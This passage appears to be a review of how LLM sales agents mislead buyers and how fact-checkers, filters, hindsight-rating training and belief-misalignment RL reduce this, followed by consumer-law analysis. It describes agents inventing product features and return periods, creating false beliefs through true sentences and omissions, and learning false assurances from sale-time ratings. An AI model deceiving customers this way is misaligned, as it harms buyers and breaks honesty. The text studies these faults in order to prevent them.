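| Llama 3, travel | 80.5% | 66.8% | 90.0% |
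| Llama 3, health | 85.1% | 76.7% | 95.9% |

WikiChat was slightly more accurate than PersuaBot with Llama 3 on donations here and on travel with soft users, although Furumai and colleagues write that PersuaBot had the highest accuracy in every experiment. Both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. PersuaBot's accuracy advantage over the unaided models is much clearer, and it was almost as persuasive as they were. On a five-point scale, annotators gave PersuaBot average persuasiveness scores between 3.6 and 4.2 across the tasks, and the unaided models between 3.6 and 4.3.

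In a test with 160 real people, 40 for each chatbot, 94.3% of PersuaBot's claims about the charity were supported, compared with 88.8% for WikiChat and 76.1% for plain GPT-3.5. People rated PersuaBot the most persuasive, with a score of 3.9 compared with 3.5 for GPT-3.5, but with groups of 40 that difference could be due to chance.

So around one claim in 18 still lacked support after this checking. One likely reason is that the last step writes new text that no later step checks. The percentages also measure agreement with the websites of the charity, Japan's tourism organisation and a US health agency, and the first two websites were written to attract donors or visitors.

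Checking can't supply facts that the documents lack. *Persuasion Games with Large Language Models* (Ramani et al., 2024) placed a fact-checker between simulated customers and agents selling insurance, bank cards and investments. The paper reports no accuracy figures, but it does record how conversations ended. Customers needed more details at the end of 63% of conversations when their mood was randomly assigned, and 47% when it was neutral. A strict checker with too few documents would produce this pattern, but so would an uninformative agent.

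Later systems mostly try to keep claims accurate at other points in the process. *AI-Salesman* retrieves sales scripts to guide each reply, the program in *AI Realtor* selects facts before the model writes, and the websites in *Selling in the Wild* used a narrower check afterwards.

### Choosing the facts first

*AI Realtor* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generate descriptions of homes for sale. The model receives the price, number of bedrooms, floor area and other attributes from the listing, so it can copy them. It also receives selling points, such as "bright room", which a small neural network predicts from the attributes.

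These selling points are much less certain than the attributes. The network learned from descriptions by human estate agents on the property website Zillow, so it predicts what an agent would say about a home like this one. It was right 69% of the time overall, compared with 54% for always guessing the more common answer. For subjective qualities such as ambience, it was right about 61% of the time. Wu, Yang and colleagues trained it only on listings with many likes for their number of views, a mild form of selection by buyers that does not favour true descriptions.

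Another step looks for unusual features by picking selling points on which the home ranks in the top 30% of at least one group of similar listings. The group can be the neighbourhood, the postcode, the city or the ten most similar homes. If the four rankings were independent, an average selling point would qualify 76% of the time ($1 - 0.7^4$). Real rankings overlap, so the figure is lower, but choosing the comparison after seeing the results makes it easy to say something true and impressive about an ordinary home. One participant who read that a flat was in the "top 2% for amenities" called the claim nonsense.

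About 100 people who knew Chicago's housing market compared pairs of descriptions without knowing who or what wrote them. They preferred the system's descriptions to those by human estate agents 70% of the time. The system's Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess, was 1318, against 1052 for plain GPT-4o and 947 for the human descriptions. The Elo gap between the system and the human descriptions implies a win rate of 89%, but the directly measured 70% is a safer figure. Part of the system's advantage came from tailoring each description to the reader's stated preferences, though a version without tailoring still scored 1151.

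For the fact check, GPT-4o found the listing attributes that a description mentioned and judged whether it stated them accurately. For attributes that must match exactly, such as the number of bathrooms, the score is

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\text{attributes stated accurately}}{\text{attributes mentioned}}$$

The system scored higher than the human estate agents on exact attributes and about the same on looser ones such as the address. Human annotators ranked the systems similarly on the exact attributes. Some of the estate agents' errors were trivial. For example, the check penalised "nearly 2,000 (1,828) sqft", which gives the right number in brackets.

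The denominator contains only attributes that are in the listing data and that the description mentions. A description therefore loses no points for leaving out an unflattering attribute or for inventing something for which the data have no field, so the two imaginary schools in New South Wales might not have lowered the score. The check also doesn't cover predictions. One of the system's descriptions promised "strong investment potential" and "financial peace of mind", which nobody can verify from a listing.

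A description can mislead even when its material is roughly true. Plain GPT-4o, for example, advertised a house with a "rare, close-to-an-Olympic-sized swimming pool bonus". In another version of the listing, the pool was in a nearby park. The participant who compared the two preferred the first because it was longer.

### Filters and handovers

A shop can check the riskiest statements with much simpler software. An output filter checks each finished reply before the customer sees it and blocks or corrects statements that conflict with the shop's data. For prices and return periods, ordinary code can find amounts, percentages and numbers of days in the reply and compare them with the record. It would catch the 60-day return period, because the recorded period is 14 days.

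Such a filter is fast and consistent because it doesn't have to interpret much, but it can miss promises for the same reason. "Take a couple of months to decide" contains no number, and "I'm sure we can do something about the price" doesn't name a discount. A language model could recognise these promises, but it would also make mistakes and add delay. Neither check would catch the claim about the HEPA filter if the shop had set it up only for prices and policies.

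The agent can also pass the customer to a person. The agents in the *Selling in the Wild* trial had a tool for this and instructions to use it when a customer asked for a person or wanted something outside the agent's remit. This covers customers who know they need help, but it works less well at turn four of the vacuum-cleaner conversation, where a question about a filter looks like an ordinary product question and the agent would have to detect that it lacks the answer. A handover also requires an available person, and only 20 of the trial's 100 sites had staffed live chat. On many of the others, a handover may have meant leaving a message.

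Restricting what the agent does is less elegant but more dependable. On the trial's three financial-advice sites, the agents explained services and booked consultations but did not recommend investments. On beauty and food sites, operators limited health claims to wording already in the product data.

### A trial on 100 websites

*Selling in the Wild* provides the only large field evidence on these safeguards. From May to September 2026, 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to no agent, the trained sales agent Javo, an agent running GPT-5.2, or, on the 20 staffed sites, human chat. The two agents had the same safeguards, and their catalogue data was refreshed every 24 hours. About 8% of visitors who were offered either agent sent it a message.

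Benjamin Tannenbaum, who wrote the paper and runs the company that sells Javo, does not claim that the study was registered, had its statistics independently reviewed or received external ethics approval, although one appendix is headed "Deviations from the Registered Plan". The paper also changes its criterion for counting Javo as no worse than human sellers. In the plan, the data must rule out a shortfall of more than 10% in sales conversions, but in the results the margin is 7%. The new margin is stricter, and Javo meets both (its estimated advantage is 0.5%, with a plausible range from −5.0% to +6.0%), but readers can't tell when or why the margin changed.

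Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent. Among visitors who used the chat, 21.6% more bought, booked or became leads with Javo than with GPT-5.2. Human auditors reviewed 2,000 conversations from each agent without knowing which agent they were reading.

| | Javo | Comparison | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with unsupported claims | 0.15% | GPT-5.2: 0.56% | 1.0% |
| Unauthorised offers | 0 | GPT-5.2: 3 | None allowed |
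| Turns with pressure tactics | 0.01% | GPT-5.2: 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Orders returned | 4.0% | No agent: 4.1% | Rise of 0.5 points |
| Bookings cancelled | 11.9% | No agent: 12.2% | Rise of 0.5 points |
| Complaints per 1,000 visitors | 0.18 | No agent: 0.20 | Rise of 0.05 |

The median conversation had eight messages with Javo and six with GPT-5.2. Assuming the agent wrote half of them, the auditors found roughly 12 turns with an unsupported claim for Javo and 34 for GPT-5.2, and the difference is probably real. By the formula for errors accumulating over a conversation, about 0.6% of Javo's conversations and 1.7% of GPT-5.2's would contain such a claim. Across everyone who used the chat, that is around 2,700 people for Javo and 7,700 for GPT-5.2.

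The difference in unauthorised offers is less certain. If both agents were equally likely to make them, all three offers would still come from the same agent one time in four. Weekly monitoring also found unauthorised discounts on two sites, which led to pauses totalling five site-days. So at least a few offers got past a filter meant to stop them.

GPT-5.2 received extra sales instructions, which told it to answer objections with catalogue facts and propose a next step. Tannenbaum added them to make the comparison of sales fairer, but they may also have raised or lowered its accuracy. He nevertheless treats everything except the models as the same, and attributes the differences between the agents to the models alone. The trial also had no agent without safeguards, so it measured the errors that remained after retrieval and filtering but not how many these had prevented.

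The return and complaint figures are reassuring about broken promises that customers notice. They are much weaker evidence that a claim about a HEPA filter is true, because a buyer who never finds out that the filter isn't HEPA won't return the machine or complain about it.

### Old records and slow checks

All these methods treat the product record as correct. If the catalogue refreshes every 24 hours, the last chair can sell at ten in the morning and a claim that it is in stock can still pass the check at six in the evening. The trial's auditors would have passed that claim too, since they counted a claim as unsupported only when the site's data on that day didn't support it. A live query to the stock system would fix this for quantities and prices, but not for outdated product details, such as a catalogue entry that still lists the old battery.

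Missing data cause a different problem, because the shop has to decide how to treat claims that the product record neither supports nor contradicts. A strict checker blocks all of them, even the claim that a vacuum cleaner has a handle. A lenient checker allows obvious claims, but a model that has learned about thousands of vacuum cleaners may treat it as obvious that this one has a HEPA filter.

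Thorough checking is also slow. PersuaBot drafts, splits, checks, searches and rewrites one step at a time, using the model for most of them. If five steps took two seconds each, the customer would wait ten seconds. The trial in *Selling in the Wild* logged any response over eight seconds as a timeout. The shop also can't show the reply word by word as the model generates it, because it hasn't been checked yet. The shop could save time by running the full procedure only on replies about safety, health or money, but it would need a quick way to recognise them. This can be difficult because a question like "Would it suit me?" is only recognisable as a health question if the program keeps track of the customer's asthma.

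### Replies made only of supported sentences

The most serious weakness of the checks described so far is that they don't catch omissions. A reply passes them all if every sentence is true and supported, even if it leaves out something important. PersuaBot's final prompt requires the model to use every strategy on its list but doesn't require it to use every retrieved fact, so the model may drop one that would hurt the sale. The audit in *Selling in the Wild* had labels for seven faults, including false scarcity and pressure after a refusal, but no label for leaving out something the buyer needed.

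Simply asking a language model whether a reply is misleading may not help much. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) examined how a Mistral model judged whether texts were deceptive. The model's explanations focused on factual correctness, and it often accepted statements that fitted the facts. A model like this would probably approve the accurate general sentence about HEPA filters.

Research on misleading news offers more specific methods. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compares the conclusions a reader would draw from a headline and picture with those she would draw from the full article. If they differ because something is missing, its system makes a small edit to the headline. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) compares an article with related coverage and distinguishes eight types of omission, several of which apply to shops, such as leaving out comparisons or minimising risks.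 *Latent Causal Void* (2026) writes out the missing fact as a sentence, which a shop could add to its reply.

The comparison of impressions would be fairly easy to adapt to selling, though none of the three was built for it. After each reply, a second model would read the conversation without the product record and list what the customer probably now believes about the product. An ordinary fact-checker would then compare those beliefs with the record. After turn three of the vacuum-cleaner conversation, the list would probably include the belief that the machine has a HEPA filter, which the record doesn't support. The agent could then add that no HEPA filter is listed in the product data.

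The news systems usually have a fuller account that contains the missing fact, but the vacuum cleaner's record has no information about the filter. The agent left out the fact that the shop doesn't know about it. The method therefore has to work from beliefs.

A shop could also measure coverage. If $N$ is the set of facts this customer needs and $M$ the set the agent has told her, then

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|M \cap N|}{|N|}$$

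Suppose the buyer with asthma needs to know the price, the running time, the true return period and that the filter is unknown. If the agent has told her only the first two by the end of the conversation, coverage is 50%. A reply that mentions one flattering attribute can get a faithfulness score of 100% under the measure from *AI Realtor*, but coverage falls with each needed fact the agent leaves out.

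The same idea could detect the flat descriptions in the book experiment. Software would count how many of the catalogue's favourable facts the assistant mentioned for each of the five books. If it mentioned six of eight for the sponsored book and one of eight for each of the others, the shop would know that the assistant had treated the books unevenly, even though every sentence was true.

Both methods would raise false alarms. If an agent corrected every inference a customer might make, the correction about the filter would be hard to notice among caveats about dust bags and cable lengths. Someone therefore has to decide which facts belong in $N$. A fixed list for each type of product could cover known faults, running costs and returns, but a model would have to add any facts that depend on the customer's situation. The shop would normally write the list, and it would lose sales by including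 facts that put customers off.

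## Training sales agents to stay truthful

A checker corrects an agent's replies without changing the agent, so the agent keeps making the same mistakes. Training can reduce how many misleading replies it drafts. Rewarding sales alone tends to increase misrepresentation, so the training must also reward or penalise something else. The published methods differ mainly in what else they reward or penalise.

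### Learning from expert replies

Zhang and colleagues trained their telemarketing agent, AI-Salesman, to answer as an expert salesperson would. They built TeleSalesCorpus, a public set of 2,000 simulated sales calls, for this training. One copy of GPT-4 played the salesperson, another played the customer and a third managed the call. After each customer message, the manager identified which of six stages the call had reached, such as introducing the promotion or handling objections. It then retrieved a similar exchange from a real call for the salesperson to use as an example.

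Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the rules for five invented advertising promotions and to generate 2,500 calls selling them. They used software to remove short, repetitive and off-topic calls. They read only 20 calls per promotion, about 100 in total, to check that the salesperson had kept to the facts, so any false claims in the rest probably stayed in. They also had more than 8,000 real calls, which they have not published.

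For the reinforcement learning, the model writes several candidate replies to the same customer message, with some reasoning before each. Each candidate's score is a weighted sum of four rewards:

$$R = w_1 R_{\text{bayes}} + w_2 R_{\text{format}} + w_3 R_{\text{len}} + w_4 R_{\text{sem}}$$

The format reward checks the layout, the length reward favours replies about as long as the expert's, and the semantic reward measures how close the reply's meaning is to the expert's. The Bayesian reward scores the reasoning $Th$ by how well it leads to the expert's reply $A^*$:

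$$R_{\text{bayes}} = \log P(Th) + \log P(A^* \mid Th)$$

The model being trained computes both probabilities, given the conversation so far. By Bayes' theorem, $P(Th \mid A^*)$ is proportional to $P(A^* \mid Th)\,P(Th)$, so the highest-scoring reasoning is the most probable reasoning behind the expert's reply.

Suppose a customer asks about a filter that the product record doesn't mention, and the expert replies that the shop doesn't know. The model generates the reasoning "the record doesn't mention one, so I should say so" with probability 0.01, and that reasoning gives the expert's reply a probability of 0.2. It generates "most of these machines have one" with probability 0.04, but that reasoning gives the reply a probability of only 0.001. The honest reasoning therefore scores higher, at −6.2 compared with −10.1. If the expert had instead invented a filter and the two reply probabilities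 were swapped, the dishonest reasoning would score higher, at −4.8 compared with −11.5.

None of the four rewards compares a claim with the product record. The Bayesian reward uses only the model's reasoning and the expert's reply, not the model's own reply. The semantic reward does use the model's reply, but it measures general meaning, so it may barely distinguish "return it within 14 days" from "return it within 60 days".

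AI-Salesman also uses scripts during the call. At each turn, a second model classifies the turn's goal, and software fetches a matching script, fills in the customer's details and adds it to the prompt. GPT-4 extracted these scripts from past calls with high conversion rates. Zhang and colleagues call the script library "pre-verified", but they describe no fact-checking step in how they built it. A false claim that helped close many deals could therefore end up in a script.

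### Better at objections, but no more accurate

GPT-4 scored each turn from 1 to 10 on seven criteria, including factual correctness, for six sales skills. It had the reference data, so it could detect an invented promotion rule, which the judge in SalesLLM could not. The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each factual average in the table is the mean of the published scores for the six skills.

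| Version | Help in the prompt | Overall mean | Factual correctness, all skills | Factual correctness, objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | A few examples | 5.46 | 5.30 | 3.92 |
| Fine-tuned | A few examples | 5.69 | 5.64 | 4.64 |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | Scripts | 5.77 | 5.71 | 4.58 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Scripts | 6.49 | 6.31 | 4.65 |

AI-Salesman (last row) improved about as much in factual correctness as in overall score, so imitating experts did make it more accurate on the whole. The extra training and the scripts made it much better than the fine-tuned model at handling objections overall (6.00 against 5.24), but no more accurate in its answers to them (4.65 against 4.64). However, the judge's safety score for objections, which covers false promises and misleading content, rose from 6.56 to 7.49.

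AI-Salesman had the scripts as well as the training, so comparing it with the untrained model can't establish how much of the improvement came from training. In a separate test, the scripts improved objection handling by 11.1% over a fixed prompt. If they helped the final model by the same percentage, it would have scored about 5.4 on objection handling without them, and the scripts account for roughly half of its gain over the untrained model's 4.77. Removing the Bayesian reward lowered the overall mean from 6.49 to 6.15, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the drop for each criterion.

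GPT-4's scores may also have been too high, since it wrote the script templates and might rate replies that resemble its own more highly. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked 30 sales professionals to play customers and choose between pairs of replies. The professionals preferred AI-Salesman to the untrained model 88.5% of the time and to the fine-tuned one 75.1% of the time. But they were judging persuasiveness and professionalism, and a confident false answer can do well on both.

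### Training on rules

A more direct approach is to train the agent on examples of the rules it must obey. Javo, the commercial agent in *Selling in the Wild*, learned from such examples to avoid unsupported claims and unauthorised discounts, and to admit to being an AI and pass the customer to a person when asked.

Without these examples, as the earlier comparison of Javo's versions showed, the agent sold slightly better but broke shop policy more often. The results for each stage of training suggest where the problem arose:

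| Version of Javo | SalesLLM score | Policy-following tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Before sales training | 5.73 | 65% |
| Trained to imitate sellers | 6.51 | 70% |
| Also trained on sales success, no rule examples | 7.13 | 58% |
| Full version, with rule examples | 7.01 | 73% |

Imitating sellers made the model slightly better at following policy. Training it to prefer replies that came before a purchase or booking then seems to have made it worse than it was at the start, and the rule examples more than reversed that decline. This assumes the imitation-only version had seen no rule examples. If it had seen some, their removal explains part of the fall to 58%.

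The repair used about 2% as many rule examples as imitation examples and lowered the SalesLLM score by 0.12 points out of 10. But the policy test covers tasks such as changing a customer's order under the shop's rules, so it is better evidence about unauthorised commitments than about invented filters. The paper gives no margin of error for these percentages.

Rules apply to what the agent says, not to what the customer concludes from it. In the vacuum-cleaner conversation, the agent's last reply follows all of Javo's rules but doesn't correct the customer's false beliefs about the filter and the return period.

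### Ratings after the product has been used

Customer ratings could take those beliefs into account if customers gave them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, an earlier paper than their work on "machine bullshit", explain why ratings at the point of sale reward false hope. At that moment the customer can only predict how useful the product will be, and the agent has just influenced her prediction. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating estimate

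$$V_{\text{sale}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

where $U(s)$ is what the customer gets from the purchase if the facts are $s$, $b$ is her belief about the facts after the conversation, and $P$ is a simulator's estimate of them. The agent can raise $V_{\text{sale}}$ by talking her into a rosier $b$. It can't change $P$ if the simulator never sees the conversation. Even an inaccurate simulator therefore gives the agent no reason to lie about the facts, because its mistakes don't depend on what the agent said.

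In one of the paper's test conversations, a customer wanted the cheapest television that could play 3D films. One set cost $1,475 and had 3D according to its record, while another cost $953 and its record didn't specify whether it had 3D. The model trained on immediate ratings told her that both sets played 3D films, so she chose the cheaper one. The model trained on hindsight ratings told her that the cheaper set's record didn't specify 3D, and she bought the $1,475 one.

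Liang and colleagues measure the result with a "true utility" score. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product she buys lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid.

| Reply | Customer buys | Utility if the cheap set lacks 3D | Utility if it has 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All of them play 3D films" | $953 set | −1 | 1 |
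| "The cheap set's record doesn't specify 3D" | $1,475 set | 1 | 0.65 |

The first customer should be happier at the checkout, because she thinks she has found what she needs for $522 less. But if the cheaper set turns out to lack 3D, her rating after using it will be the lower of the two.

But the false assurance can also turn out well. If the cheap set has 3D with probability $h$, the assurance scores $2h - 1$ on average and the honest reply scores $1 - 0.35h$. If ratings follow this score, the assurance is rated higher once $h$ exceeds about 85%. Hindsight training therefore discourages claims that turn out badly, but not necessarily claims made without evidence. An agent could learn to promise a HEPA filter whenever nearly all similar machines have one.

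During training, Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and simulated what happened after each purchase. With immediate feedback, Llama-2-7B achieved an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. With hindsight feedback, the rating fell to 0.41 but the utility rose to 0.18. The utility was still positive (0.12) when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself.

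Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants could ask about the price and the feature they needed before deciding whether to buy and rating the service. After learning whether the product met their requirement, buyers rated the service again and chose whether to keep their purchase.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
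|---|---|---|
| Rating at the sale, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buyers would have rated the two models equally good in a satisfaction survey at the end of the chat. The difference appeared only when they learned the facts. The paper's very small p-values make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because participants in the same scenario read replies written in advance, so there were far fewer than 200 independent conversations. Still, the gap in regret is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance in the choice of the ten scenarios.

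Simulation has an advantage over waiting for returns and bad reviews. The buyer with asthma may never discover what kind of filter she has, but a training program can give the simulated customer that information, provided someone knows it. The simulation also has to run for long enough, since a poor filter might take months to affect someone's health. With a discount factor $\gamma$, stopping after $N$ periods can miss up to a fraction $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the largest possible difference between two outcomes. If each month counts for 10% less than the one before, three months of hindsight can miss up to 66% of that difference, and two years can miss up to 7%.

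Hindsight training also depends on what the customer learns after buying. In one failure case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained agent told her that the $950 one was the only suitable option, and she bought it. It had the racks she wanted, so she had no reason to regret buying it unless she found out about the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues attribute this failure to "partial hindsight", in which the customer learns only about the product she bought. They also tested a version in which the customer gets full information, which should expose such omissions.

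### Measuring false beliefs

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) penalise a model for the buyer's false beliefs, without waiting for a purchase to go wrong. In their main training task, the model tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The house has a garage and a basement, but it is small and has no backyard, and the neighbourhood is noisy. Another model plays a trusting buyer, and a judge estimates what the buyer believes about each of these five features.

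Write the facts as a list of ones and zeros, $\phi$, and the buyer's beliefs after the seller's $t$-th message as $b^t$. The distance $\lVert \phi - b^t \rVert_1$ adds up how wrong she is about each fact. After $n$ messages from the seller, *belief misalignment* is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert \phi - b^n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b^0 \rVert_1\right)$$

It is positive if the seller moves the buyer's beliefs further from the truth, and negative if closer.

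The measure can be applied to the vacuum cleaner conversation using four statements: the vacuum costs £249, it runs for 40 minutes, the shop has confirmed that it has a HEPA filter, and the customer has 60 days to return it. The first two are true and the others are false. Nobody knows what filter the machine has, but the third statement is still false because it is about what the shop has confirmed. Suppose the customer believes none of the four at the start, and the general sentence about HEPA filters makes her 70% sure of the third.

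| Seller's turn | Change in distance from the truth |
|---|---|
| 1. Price and running time | −2 |
| 2. "Beautifully fresh, gentle clean" | 0 |
| 3. HEPA filters trap fine dust | +0.7 |
| 4. This model has a sealed HEPA filter | +0.3 |
| 5. 60 days to return it | +1 |
| 6. A charge lasts 40 minutes | 0 |

The agent now loses more points for the true sentence at turn three than for the fabrication at turn four, because the true sentence did more to create the false belief. A count of false sentences would penalise only the fabrication. In the actual experiments, the judge gave a yes-or-no answer for each belief, so the agent would have lost either a full point or nothing for turn three.

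The changes add up to zero because two true beliefs cancelled out two false ones, which makes a badly misleading conversation look harmless. The measure still works as a training signal, because an honest agent would have finished at −2, or −0.33 after dividing by the six turns. For the same reason, it rewards the seller for correcting a mistaken belief the buyer already had.

Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 conversations were. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements. The next-best measure, how much the listener's beliefs change in any direction, reached 0.74. With so few conversations, the difference between 0.79 and 0.74 could easily be due to chance.

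The table shows results for the house task. Lower belief misalignment is better, and the task reward measures the seller's success.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 70B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 27B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
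| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning against misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Telling models to be truthful did not reliably reduce deception. With the instruction, Llama 70B's deception score rose from 0.67 to 0.75, while Gemma's fell from 0.48 to 0.33. Reinforcement learning over whole conversations worked much better, reducing deception by 77.6% (from 0.49 to 0.11), the paper's headline result.

That percentage depends on where the scale's zero lies. The raw measure can be negative, but the published scores run from 0 to 1. If Abdulhai and colleagues mapped the full range evenly onto that scale, a score of 0.5 means no net change in what the buyer knows. Buyers would then have ended about as well informed as they started with the original model, and much better informed with the trained one. The improvement is real under either reading, but under this one "77.6% less deception" would misdescribe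 it.

Task performance fell from 0.53 to 0.40 after training, a drop of about a quarter that a shop would notice, though the paper says there was no significant sacrifice in performance. Honesty may explain some of the loss, because the house never matched everything the buyer wanted, and an honest seller should lose some viewings. The filtered fine-tuning casts some doubt on this explanation, since it halved the misalignment score with almost no loss in performance.

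The model with the best result was rewarded in training only for leaving listeners with accurate beliefs, not for persuading them. One version in the paper's table was trained on both aims, with a different algorithm. It scored 0.41 for the task and 0.29 for misalignment, almost the same as its counterpart trained on accuracy alone (0.39 and 0.28). So there is still little evidence about how truthful an agent stays when it is also trained to sell.

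### What each penalty can reach

The table compares the methods on faults from the vacuum-cleaner conversation and on one like the dishwasher case. AI-Salesman has no column because its reward penalises distance from an expert's reply, and that reply may contain any of these faults.

| Fault | Count of false sentences | Rule examples | Hindsight rating | Belief measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented HEPA filter | Penalised if the judge requires evidence | Penalised | Penalised if the machine has none | Penalised |
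| Invented 60-day return period | Penalised | Penalised | Penalised if she tries to use it | Penalised |
| True sentence that implies a filter | Missed | Usually missed | Penalised if the machine has none | Penalised |
| No mention of a cheaper suitable machine | Missed | Missed | Penalised if she learns about it | Penalised if it is on the list of facts |

Only measures of customer regret and false beliefs can detect misleading omissions, and both depend on someone deciding which facts matter. Hindsight training requires information about what the customer would later find out, and the belief measure requires a list of statements to ask about.

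No one has tested whether the belief measure would catch the third fault in practice. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a buyer is truthfully told that a house has many bathrooms and wrongly assumes it has many bedrooms. They left such links between facts out of their experiments because human annotators would have struggled to judge them reliably. They also warn that their measures may miss manipulative framing and strategic ambiguity. The judge estimates only what a trusting simulated buyer believes, so a real customer who draws a different conclusion could still be misled.

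A company that wants both sales and honesty has to decide how much a false belief should cost. Suppose the reward is 1 for a sale, minus $\lambda$ times belief misalignment. In a conversation with $n$ replies from the agent, one extra false belief costs $\lambda/n$ if the judge notices it. If the judge notices a share $s$ of false beliefs, and the lie raises the chance of a sale by $\Delta$, training discourages the lie only when

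$$\lambda > \frac{n\Delta}{s}$$

With six replies and a judge that notices 90% of false beliefs, $\lambda$ must be above 0.13 to deter a lie that adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a sale. A lie about the one feature the customer needs might add 50 points, and deterring it would take a $\lambda$ above 3.3. A penalty set for the average lie would therefore still leave the agent better off falsely telling the buyer with asthma that the machine has a HEPA filter. An agent that draws out the conversation weakens the deterrent further, because doubling the number of replies halves the penalty for each false belief.

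## Consumer law and who answers for a false claim

A company that trains its own sales agent decides how heavily to penalise it for leaving a customer with a false belief, but consumer law adds a penalty outside the company's control. Most of the rules are older than language models and apply to whatever a business tells its customers. It is harder to say how they apply to a reply that no person wrote, and which company is liable when the reply is false.

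### Three legal tests

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. The FTC (1983) explained its test in a policy letter to Congress. It finds deception when

1. a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead customers,
2. those customers are acting reasonably in the circumstances, and
3. the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

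The FTC doesn't have to show that the practice misled anyone or that the seller intended it to, so it doesn't need to settle whether a model "knows" it has no evidence that a product has a HEPA filter. Intent can still help to prove a case, because the FTC presumes that a reading of a claim is reasonable if the seller intended it. When a model generates the claim, the system prompt is probably the closest thing to evidence of intent.

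Since 6 April 2025, the United Kingdom's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* has prohibited misleading actions and omissions that are likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Even true information can be misleading because of how the seller presents it. Misleading omissions include leaving out information the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, and hiding a commercial purpose that isn't clear from the context.

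A stricter rule applies when a seller describes a product and gives its price so that the customer can decide whether to buy. The seller must then provide certain facts, including the main characteristics, the total price and the identity of anyone it is acting for, unless the context already makes them clear. Omitting a required fact is unfair even if it would not have changed the customer's decision.

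The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a similar test. Under Article 6, a presentation is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and change her decision, even if the information in it is correct. Article 7 covers omissions of material information.

The EU's AI Act adds two rules. Article 5 has banned manipulative techniques since February 2025, but the ban has a threshold of significant harm. The directive has no such threshold, so it is more useful for a £249 vacuum cleaner. Article 50 requires companies that provide chatbots to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't require disclosure of who pays for the chatbot's advice. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied this duty from 2 August 2026, though companies should check the text as amended in July 2026 for the current date.

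### The vacuum cleaner under these tests

The invented HEPA filter is the easiest case. According to the FTC, an objective claim in an advertisement implies that the seller has grounds for it, so a claim without a reasonable basis is deceptive. Turn four would therefore be deceptive even if the machine had the filter. UK law reaches nearly the same result through its rules of proof. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the Act, advises sellers to have evidence for their factual claims. According to its guidance, *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), the CMA or a court may treat a claim as false if the seller can't produce any. The law on this point is closer to faithfulness than to factuality because it concerns whether the seller has support for the claim.

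The 60-day return period is also straightforward, because it is a specific promise about the terms of sale and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. The shop could avoid most of the trouble by honouring it. But a generous return period would not excuse the lie about the filter. In a case against the retailer Sears, the FTC held that a money-back guarantee is no defence, because it doesn't compensate customers for the time and expense of returning a large item.

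The true sentence about HEPA filters in general is harder to prosecute, though it can still meet all three tests. If a seller's words convey two meanings to reasonable customers and one is false, the FTC holds the seller liable for the false one. A material practice is deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable customers. Most people with asthma would probably infer that the machine has such a filter, but the FTC might want a survey or testimony to establish that, which it wouldn't need for an express claim. Materiality is easier to establish because the FTC treats claims that significantly involve health as material.

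Sellers usually defend phrases like "a beautifully fresh, gentle clean" as *puffery*, meaning exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. The FTC generally doesn't pursue puffery, or subjective claims about how something feels or smells. The EU directive also allows exaggerated statements that nobody would take literally. However, the FTC rejected the defence when a seller called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the seller's other exaggerated claims made customers more likely to believe that description.

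The agent's phrase has a similar problem. It could be puffery on a poster, but it could be deceptive in this chat because it answered a question about asthma. When a seller aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The UK Act has a comparable rule for people whose health makes them vulnerable in a way the seller could foresee, and this customer had just told the agent about her health.

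A notice under the chat window that "AI can make mistakes" probably wouldn't protect the shop. The FTC says routine disclaimers may not cure a misleading message. Even telling the customer the truth before she pays may not be enough if a deceptive claim first attracted her.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. It also linked to the airline's bereavement policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

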